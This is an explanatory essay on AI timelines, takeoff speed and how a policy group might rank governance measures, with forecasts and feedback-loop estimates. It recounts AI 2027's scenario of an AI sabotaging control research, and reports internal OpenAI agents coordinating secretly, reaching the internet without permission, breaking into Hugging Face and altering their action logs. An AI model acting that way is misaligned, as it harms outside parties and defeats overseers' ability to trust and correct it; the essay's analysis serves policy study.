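# Short AI timelines, rapid takeoff and the priority of governance measures today

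## The decision and the terms it uses

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI systems will reach a given level of ability. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree widely about both. Some expect a leading company to hand its research over to AI within a year or two and pull far ahead of everyone else within months. Others expect the change to take decades, or to happen gradually and at many companies at once. The disagreement matters for AI policy because laws, inspectorates and treaties take years to build and do little good if they arrive after the events they were meant to address.

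A policy organisation might have twelve staff-years available and four proposals to choose from. It could draft a bill requiring large AI companies to admit outside auditors, or press the companies to promise in writing to tell the government when AI systems take over most of their research. It could also work towards an agreement between the United States and China on limits to AI training, or towards a new public agency with its own engineers. The written promise might be in place by next summer, while the agency might need five years before it could inspect anything competently. Twelve staff-years is not enough for all four, so the organisation must decide what to start this month without knowing whether it has one year or twenty in which to act.

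### Terms

A governance measure is any law, regulation, company rule, institution or agreement between states that changes what AI developers do. Its lead time runs from the day work on it starts to the day it constrains those developers, which is often well after it is adopted.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets the threshold at outperforming at least 90 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) pointed out that neither gave a definition or a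 test. No generally accepted test exists. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports that AI met some older definitions several years ago but still lacks faculties that others treat as essential.

That word is too loose to set a deadline by. Automated AI research, meaning AI systems that do the research and engineering behind better AI systems, is a firmer milestone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a version of it called the superhuman AI researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI.

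A timeline is a probability distribution over the date of such a milestone, such as "a 30 percent chance by the end of 2028 and 60 percent by 2035." A single date, such as "AGI by 2030," does not qualify. Short timelines are scenarios in which AI systems take over all AI research within about two years. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), from the research group Forethought, uses nearly the same cutoff, counting full automation by the end of 2027 as short, by 2035 as medium and by 2045 as long.

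Takeoff is rapid if it takes months and slow if it takes many years. These terms are relative to how fast institutions act. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a small example of institutional speed. The US drug regulator must announce its advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead, and even during the pandemic it held a key meeting on a COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out.

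The leading developer is the company whose internal models are the most capable at a given time, whether or not the public can use them. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to override every rival and every outside check. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's original phrase was "decisive strategic advantage", meaning one sufficient for complete world domination. Katja Grace (2014) opened an online discussion of the idea in *Superintelligence 7*, where one participant suggested that the United States had such an advantage in 1945, when it alone held the atomic bomb. Another doubted it, since the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of much of its territory and industry. Grace added that even if the country could have dominated the world, a small group inside it would have found that hard. A company would face the same difficulty, because it would have to deal with its own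 government as well as its competitors.

### Three separate claims

People who worry about short timelines often argue from the claims that AGI is near, that takeoff will be rapid, and that one developer will be ahead when it starts. Each can be true without the others. In the simulations behind the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the runs diverge after human researchers become obsolete. Some reach superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) within months. In others, the acceleration fades and further progress has to wait for more computing power.

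The claims support one another. Forethought gives two reasons why an early AGI makes a rapid takeoff more likely. First, if improvements in AI are easy to find, AGI will come sooner and progress after it will also be faster. Second, the fastest feedback loop, in which AI improves software, is probably easier to automate than the slower ones that run through chip design and chip factories. A rapid takeoff would also make a lead matter more. A six-month lead that would only annoy competitors at an ordinary pace could amount to years of ordinary progress during a rapid takeoff. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined Grace's discussion, agreed that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive advantage, but saw little reason to think AI is exceptional without them.

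The best measure depends on which of the claims hold. The organisation might, for example, want to place outside inspectors inside the leading company, with the power to stop an internal model from doing research unsupervised. If all three claims are true, this looks like a good use of its time, because only one company matters and a single contract or order could be in force within months. If AGI is near and takeoff is rapid, but four companies are within weeks of one another, inspectors at one company would slow only that company, so a weaker rule that binds all four does more. If only the first claim holds and takeoff lasts a decade, legislators can watch the early failures, pass a law and amend it, and the permanent agency with its own engineers works better than anything put together in a hurry. The agency is also a good choice if takeoff is rapid but twenty years away, provided it already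 holds powers it can use when takeoff begins.

Treating the claims as one also makes the scenario seem more likely than it is. Someone might give a 60 percent chance to AGI arriving soon, 50 percent to a rapid takeoff if it does, and 50 percent to a single clear leader if both happen. Together, those estimates give the whole scenario a 15 percent chance, far below the 60 percent for near AGI, the claim with which the argument usually begins.

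### From Good to *AI 2027*

The idea of a runaway acceleration goes back to the mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine*, Good (1966) imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought that building the first one would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. He argued for acceleration, but his argument does not establish whether the explosion would take months or decades, or how many projects would share in it.

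Those became the questions in dispute. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, starts from Good's paragraph and has a separate section on whether an explosion would be local, inside one project, or distributed over many. The economist Robin Hanson argued for a gradual takeoff, as Christiano later did. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) reasoned that somebody will build a slightly worse version of AGI before anybody builds AGI itself, and that this version would already transform the economy and the balance of military power. If he is right, nobody would go straight from an ordinary world to a dominant position. He still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

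In this debate, a takeoff called "slow" can still be very fast by ordinary standards. According to AI Impacts, Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days. Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 percent annual growth a doubling takes about 23 years, so his slow takeoff would still be the most abrupt economic change on record. Tom Davidson, in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, instead measured the time from AI that can readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Astral Codex Ten summarised his forecast as about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. People had been calling this kind of takeoff slow, though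 all of it would fit within a four-year presidential term.

The question reached a wide public in April 2025 through *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). JD Vance, the US vice president, told an interviewer that he had read it. The scenario follows a company called OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. Its AI systems come close to fully automating coding in early 2027, China steals the leading model, and within about a year of automated coding the company has superintelligence. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they race on, and by 2030 the AI has killed almost everyone. In the other they slow down for a few months and switch to a safer design, which happens to work.

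All three claims are true in that story, so they are easy to mistake for a single claim. The authors were uncertain about the date. At publication, 2027 was their single most likely year, but their median estimates were later. In AXRP's episode *50* (2026), a podcast interview, the co-author Eli Lifland said that they had aimed to get the main points right and filled in details that were each unlikely. They also tried for a while to write a good ending that did not depend on two or three months being enough to make the AI safe, but could not find one whose geopolitics seemed realistic. This suggests that they think it is hard to gain more time at a late stage, though their failure to write a plausible story is weak evidence that it can't be done.

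Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on measurable quantities was roughly 65 percent as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted, and in July 2026 they raised that to about 75 percent. By November, after new evidence of acceleration at the AI company Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The same month, Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objected that the measured gains come from tasks whose answers a computer can check and need not extend to the judgement that research requires.

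### How to compare two measures

An organisation that picks the forecast it finds most convincing and plans for that future alone will often choose badly. The better rule counts every scenario. The value of a measure is the sum, over scenarios, of the probability of the scenario times what the measure changes if that scenario comes about:

V(m) = Σ P(s) × Δ(m, s)

P(s) is the probability of scenario s, and Δ(m, s) is the difference that measure m makes in it, compared with the organisation doing nothing. Forethought uses the same two factors and calls the second one leverage, meaning how much a given effort changes the outcome in a given scenario. In one of its examples, supporting candidates for junior political office has more leverage if AGI is far off, because the candidates have time to rise. Detailed plans that use existing techniques have more leverage if AGI is close.

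An invented example illustrates the rule. The full scenario, in which all three claims are true, has the 15 percent probability given above, and all other scenarios together have the remaining 85 percent. Both measures require the same twelve staff-years, and their effects are measured as percentage-point reductions in the chance of a disaster.

| Measure | Effect in the full scenario (15%) | Effect otherwise (85%) | Value |
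|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors at the leading company | 8 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Permanent public agency | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |

The inspectors are the better choice, although the organisation thinks they will very likely turn out to have been useless. The odds against the full scenario are 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1, so the inspectors are worth choosing if they would change more than 5.7 times as much in their scenario as the agency would in its own. Their value falls in the same proportion whether the organisation lowers its probability for the scenario or its chance of having inspectors in place in time. If that chance is only even, the 8 falls to 4, the value falls to 0.6, and the agency becomes the better choice.

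A writer for the newsletter Multiplier used this kind of weighting to decide whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The writer assumed the degree would make each later year of work, up to 2036, 40 percent more effective. The weights came from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who puts 15 percent of the importance of decisions about AI before 2029, 25 percent in 2029–2032, 20 percent in 2033–2036 and the rest later. Counting importance alone, taking the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, and skipping it scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. The writer then supposed that work done before 2029 has three times the leverage of work in the eight years after. That raises the 15 to 45, so skipping the degree scores 90 and taking it still scores 63.

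The writer admits that the multiplier of three may be quite wrong, but any value above 1.2 reverses the choice. A more doubtful assumption is that someone new to an entry-level job does as much good in 2027 as they would in 2032. With a multiplier of three, the degree is again the better choice if they would be less than 40 percent as effective in those first two years as in 2032.

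## How a leading developer could set off a rapid takeoff

### The feedback loop

Whether the full scenario deserves a probability of 15 percent or 1 percent depends largely on whether one company could accelerate so sharply. The argument that it could starts from a feedback loop. The company uses its best model for AI research, and the model finds, for instance, a way to get equally good answers from half the computation. The company's existing chips can then run twice as many copies of the model. If the model finds a better training method instead, the next model is a better researcher. Either way, the next improvement comes sooner. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, but a company can start using better software almost at once.

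In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make the fullest recent case that this loop could compress years of progress into months. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They point out that the loop is already partly running. Anthropic reports that AI systems completed 1 percent of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 percent in August. However, GPT-6 still fails at some research debugging that experienced OpenAI staff can finish in hours or days.

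Full automation would greatly enlarge the research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in a run of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the tokens per run gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million if the per-run figure is off by a factor of ten. Leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power than today's models, and it includes chips that now serve customers.

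### The returns to research effort

Even with millions of extra researchers, progress may not keep accelerating, because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The returns to research effort, r, measure how fast this happens. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) defines r as the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles, so r is 1 if efficiency doubles and 2 if it quadruples.

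Let S be the level of software, measured by how much research the same chips can do with it. By the definition of r, the total effort needed to reach level S is proportional to S^(1/r), and so is the effort needed for each further 1 percent. If AI does all the research, the labour available each month is proportional to S, since better software means more AI researchers on the same chips. Dividing the labour available by the labour needed gives the pace of progress:

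growth rate of S ∝ S ÷ S^(1/r) = S^(1 − 1/r)

When r is below 1, the exponent is negative, so progress slows as software improves. When r is exactly 1, the pace is constant. When r is above 1, each doubling of S takes less time than the one before.

Suppose that r is 1.5 and that efficiency is growing sixfold a year when full automation begins, which means doubling about every 4.6 months. The exponent is then one third, so the pace rises tenfold once S has risen a thousandfold. Adding up the time for every step on the way gives

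time to a tenfold pace = 0.9 ÷ ((1 − 1/r) × ln 6) = 0.9 ÷ (0.333 × 1.79) ≈ 1.5 years

The result is very sensitive to r:

| r | Time for each doubling of software | Software gain at a tenfold pace | Time to a tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer than the last | – | never |
| 1.0 | same as the last | – | never |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 1,000,000-fold | 3.0 years |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 1,000-fold | 1.5 years |
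| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 130-fold | 1.1 years |

Chan and colleagues reach almost the same figure. Using Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields of AI research, they calculate that the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The close match is partly a coincidence. The rule above assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. Chan and colleagues generalize this rule by raising the number of researchers to a power λ, which they set at 1.40, so doubling the researchers multiplies the pace by 2.6. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, follows the usual practice in economics of keeping λ at or below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. With Chan and colleagues' average r of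 about 1.39, reaching the tenfold pace would take 21 months if λ is 1 and three and a half years if λ is 0.5.

The formula also can't hold indefinitely. With r at 1.5, it predicts that software becomes infinitely good about two months after the pace reaches ten times today's. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen, and Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Lower values of r are therefore less threatening than the table suggests. At 1.2, software would have to improve a millionfold before the pace reached ten times today's, and it might reach the limits first.

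### What could slow the loop

The estimates of r are weak. Ho and Whitfill counted published papers as a stand-in for research effort, although language models have borrowed important ideas from computer vision and other fields. Their 90 percent intervals are 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning. The historical data also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains credited to software may have come from larger computers. That would make the estimates too high, while leaving out improvements made after a model's initial training would make them too low. When they used OpenAI's staff and computing budget instead of paper counts, their figures implied an r of about 0.96.

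In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a measure closer to the size of an AI workforce: how quickly the computation needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen. His central estimate of r is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52, and he concludes that the loop is close to the threshold between fading and accelerating. For ranking governance measures, the loop's speed matters as much as whether it fades or accelerates, and an r slightly above 1 does not by itself produce a rapid takeoff. If r is 1.07, the rule above gives a tenfold pace only after nearly eight years, or about fifteen at the slower rate of efficiency gains that Tadepalli uses.

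#### Computing power for experiments

Automated AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to think of them. If the important experiments must be nearly as large as the best models, a million extra researchers would spend most of their time waiting for results. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, σ, from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. Extra researchers can make up for missing computing power if σ is above 1, but not for any of it if σ is 0.

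They got opposite answers from the same data, depending on how they measured research computing. When they treated all of it as equal, σ was 2.58, which leaves room for an explosion. It fell to about zero, which practically rules one out, when they counted only how many near-frontier experiments a company could run. The 27 observations are too few to show which version is right. They also had to assume that every company always spent a third as much computing power on research as on training, a ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate for the same company and year that puts 90 percent of research and development computing into experiments and 10 percent into final training runs. The two figures may define research differently, but a gap that wide especially undermines the second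 result, which depends on how many experiments a company can run.

An intermediate value would limit the acceleration without preventing it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a standard formula in which labour and computing power are moderate complements. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would raise the pace at most about thirtyfold. That would still be too fast for any legislature to keep up with, but the loop has to produce those researchers itself and may fade before it does. In an appendix, Ho and Whitfill consider a case where computing power accounts for two thirds of research effort. The effective r is then a third of their original estimates, or roughly 0.4 to 0.6, and the loop fades.

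This is probably the most serious evidence against a runaway acceleration, although it depends on a guess about how companies divide their research budgets. It does not rule out a short burst. Suppose the workforce suddenly grows a thousandfold, from thousands of people to the equivalent of millions. If labour accounts for one third of research effort, total effort rises tenfold, the cube root of a thousand. Progress would start at ten times today's pace and then slow. With the r of 1.5 used earlier (before the cut to a third), it would return to today's pace after about 18 months. By then software would have improved a thousandfold, compared with about fifteenfold at today's pace. Automation is more likely to arrive in stages, which would spread the burst out. Even so, a feedback loop that fades could give a leading developer about a year of very rapid progress.

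#### Data

AI companies have relied heavily on text from the internet, and Chan and colleagues expect the supply to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly escaped this limit by letting models attempt problems and learn from which attempts succeed. AI research suits this method fairly well, since a model can change a training program, run it and measure the result. Biology suits it less, because feedback requires slow, expensive laboratory work. A shortage of data might therefore do more to limit a takeoff to certain fields than to prevent one, and the leading developer could have AI that is superhuman at programming and hacking well before it has AI that is superhuman at biology.

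#### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

If AI did 90 percent of research tasks and the other 10 percent were indispensable, the company could move all its people to those remaining tasks and get them done ten times as fast. Adding more AI researchers would not raise the pace any further, so further acceleration would depend on how quickly the human share of tasks shrank.

Tadepalli estimates this from tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete half of the time. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. By his calculation, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people, so the human share shrinks more than three times as fast as an explosion would require. However, the interval around his estimate is wide and includes values too low for an explosion. He also assumes that a model can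 do every task below a certain length and none above it, but choosing which of five research directions to pursue may take an experienced scientist ten minutes and still be harder to automate than a week of programming. Salvaggio's objection about judgement also applies, because the 96 tasks behind the estimate come from a test suite for software and research work.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of model-building than with others, which would produce what they call growth spurts. For example, if the low-level code that runs a model uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its efficiency. If training has two necessary stages that use equal amounts of computing power, reducing one stage's use to zero only halves the total. Progress would surge while AI worked through the easy parts and then stall on the rest. An outside observer could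 easily mistake such a spurt for the start of a takeoff.

#### Long training runs

A frontier training run can take three months or more. At the tenfold pace in the example above, software doubles about every two weeks. If each round of improvement required training a new model from scratch, every model would have to be nearly ninety times as efficient as the last to keep up that pace. Companies can avoid part of the wait by improving a model they have already trained, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much improvement this allows.

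Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. He proves that if it cannot shrink towards zero, progress may still be faster than exponential but cannot reach infinity in a finite time. This is only mildly reassuring for policy, since it does not rule out a tenfold pace. Long runs would also mean larger jumps from one model to the next, and Ord writes that society would then lose the chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate ability.

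#### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

According to Cunningham and colleagues, the loop could keep accelerating without more people or chips only if each one-point gain on the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research organisation, raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimate that the actual increase has been about 9 percent a point since coding agents appeared. GPT-5.5 scores about eight points higher than GPT-5, according to Epoch AI. A gain of that size would double research productivity at 9 percent a point and triple it at 15 percent.

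The 9 percent figure is based on gains reported by engineers, which are often unreliable, and it predates METR's report of a marked acceleration at Anthropic in November. Cunningham and colleagues also think the figure has been rising. The evidence so far is consistent with the loop crossing the threshold within a year or two, but also with it stalling on experiments or on the last human tasks. Researchers who study the loop don't know enough to justify an organisation giving either outcome less than about a one-in-five chance.

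### What a lead becomes

A company working at ten times its old pace makes thirty months' worth of progress in three months. In the most extreme case, its nearest rival is three months behind, does not accelerate, and needs two and a half years to cover the same ground. If the rival also automates its research and follows the same path three months later, then with r at 1.5 it is working at four times the old pace when the leader reaches ten times. The gap between them is then worth about 18 months of progress at the old pace. The lead is still three months on the calendar, but the leader's software is now more than fifteen times as good as the rival's, compared with about 1.6 times at the start.

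The spread of AI capabilities to other developers works against this. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have stayed fairly close to the best commercial ones. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports a lag of six to seven months in hacking and other cyber skills. The true lag may be longer, since *How far behind are open models* reports that it is almost twice as long on private tests as on public ones.

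All of these figures compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A leader that stopped releasing its best systems could have a lead much larger than the published lag, and outsiders would have no way to measure it.

Secrecy would also make it harder for followers to keep up through distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, a joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies and concluded that distillation had significantly shortened their development times. A month later, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses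 against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the data collected by 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these claims. But even if its defences are much less effective than it reports, nobody outside a company can distil a model by questioning it if the company uses it only internally.

Keeping a model's existence secret does not prevent its theft if spies or dishonest employees already work for the developer. In *AI 2027*, China steals the leading model this way. But a thief gets the software without the chips. With a tenth of the leader's computing power, it could run only a tenth as many AI researchers, and if the pace of progress depends on their number, it would soon fall behind again. Theft therefore helps most when the thief already has large data centres, as a major state or a rival company would.

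A company that leads in AI research could also fail to turn its lead into a decisive advantage in time, even if the feedback loop followed the formula. Chan and colleagues think cyberspace is one place where a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, but much else depends on factories, materials and experiments, which better software speeds up only a little.

### Who decides, and how quickly

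If a takeoff is rapid, the most important decisions come before any product launch. Someone at the leading company decides whether a new model may run experiments without supervision, how many chips to move from serving customers to research, and whether the model may help design its successor. The company can do all of this through internal deployment, which means using a model inside the company that built it. Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation could happen without outsiders seeing it, and they want companies to report on it. A law that applies only when a company releases a model would not cover these decisions.

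Outsiders can still bear the consequences. In 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of about 1,200 internal agents (AI systems that act on their own), each of which was supposed to work in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to get private information. They also tried to alter the records of their actions.

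Ordinary lawmaking is too slow if it starts after the acceleration has begun. With r at 1.5, if drafting began on the day of full automation, a bill that took two years from first draft to enforcement would take effect six months after the pace had reached ten times today's. Executives and officials would have to make even urgent decisions much faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the Cuban missile crisis happening ten times faster, so that it lasts 31 hours and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. A measure meant for a rapid takeoff therefore has to be in force beforehand, or at least be ready for someone with existing authority to activate within days.

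If the loop fades and takeoff is slow, outsiders can see much more of the process. Progress then depends on more chips, electricity and data, and a government can see a power station or data centre years before it opens. Companies also need revenue to pay for these inputs, which pushes them to release their models, so regulators and rivals can study each generation before the next arrives.

When several developers are level, no single company makes the decisive choices, and one that holds back alone may only lose its place to another. But a rapid takeoff could turn a tie into a lead. Suppose two companies have equally good models when both finish automating their research, and one has twice as many chips. If the pace of progress is proportional to the number of AI researchers, the company with more chips runs twice as many and starts at twice the pace. With r at 1.5, it would reach ten times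 today's pace in about eight months, when the other would still be at less than twice today's pace. A regulator who waited for a clear leader before acting would have only those eight months, and the two companies would still look roughly equal in the early months.

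## How to put probabilities on short timelines

A regulator who waits until a takeoff is unmistakable may have only months left to act, so an organisation has to write down its probabilities while the evidence is still mixed. It also has to record them in a form it can revise, because some of the best-known forecasts moved by a year or more within a few months in 2026.

### Writing the forecast

A forecast should start from a precisely defined milestone. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put his median for an "automated coder" at November 2027 and gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. An automated coder is an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. Confusing the two milestones would mean misreading his forecast by about a year.

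A forecast should also state any condition on its date. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) assumes that developers go as fast as is technically feasible. An organisation working for a slowdown should keep that assumption in its baseline and estimate the chance of a slowdown separately. Otherwise its baseline assumes the success of the measures it is trying to rank.

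It then needs probabilities for several dates. The three forecasters gave these for the automated coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo and Halstead agreed on the 10 percent date but differed by twenty years on the 90 percent date. A measure taking effect in January 2030 had little more than a one in ten chance of arriving before the automated coder on Kokotajlo's figures, and an even chance on Lifland's.

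A rapid takeoff is more likely if AGI comes early, so its probability needs a separate estimate for each arrival period. Forecasters also differ on how long takeoff would take. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported that, in February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the time from full coding automation to superintelligence was about one year and Lifland's was about two.

The organisation should also record in advance what evidence would change its probabilities. For example, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* commits its author to radically shorter timelines if one specific claim about an Anthropic model proves true, and calls for an outside party to survey Anthropic's staff about the claim.

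### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) probably moved forecasts more than any other evidence that year. A METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks inside the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

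METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When the calculation included every developer's models, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that the earlier scores may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's models, or that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do.

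METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase in pace, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. On that guess, AI alone would produce a speed-up of about 1.7 times if the pace is 1.9 times the old one, and about 1.3 times if the pace is 1.4 times the old one. The lower figure of 1.3 is the top of the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

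Doubling the pace of overall progress would require a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who took no part in the assessment, estimated its size in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability grows through better software and more training computation. If only software progress speeds up, it must go two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better software takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, the researchers' speed-up must be the square of the software speed-up, or about four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so she settled on roughly ten times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

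Outsiders cannot check the most important parts of the assessment because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for the 80 percent guess. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers go faster. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that the remaining data also fit well with a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

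The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page of comments begun in 2024), offers a different explanation for the acceleration. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and coding agents were then too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025, so it may have got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later. If so, Anthropic's progress should now continue at a steady, higher rate, whereas the rate should keep rising if AI is driving the acceleration. The next few models will help to show which explanation is right.

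### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work in August. Campbell (2026) brought the figure to a wider public in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the measure from inside the company.

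The share of work that AI leads doesn't measure how much AI speeds up the whole. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74), far below Cotra's tenfold estimate. Both figures can be right only if AI also greatly speeds up the work that people still lead.

Staff surveys address speed directly but depend on people's impressions. According to The Decoder, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic employees in March 2026 was that Mythos Preview raised their output fourfold. Developers were also producing eight times as much code as before Claude Code, though Anthropic said this figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, its wording and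 the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

How these answers change over time may be more reliable than the answers themselves. In August, Lifland and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic's staff had estimated the speed-up in coding at 1.25 times, then at 4 times seven months later. Employees may well exaggerate, but their exaggeration would have to be growing quickly to explain that rise.

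### OpenAI's pretraining record

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text, before it is trained to reason or answer questions. Pretraining loss measures how poorly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record and proposed loss as a shared measure for pacing. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

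Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to a record of pretraining loss for 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (METR, 2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. A developer starting from 0.76 would reach that range in about five or six months at the recent rate, or in about three years at the older one.

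The faster fall may be temporary. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with spare computing power. A company catching up this way would slow down again once it had used up the backlog.

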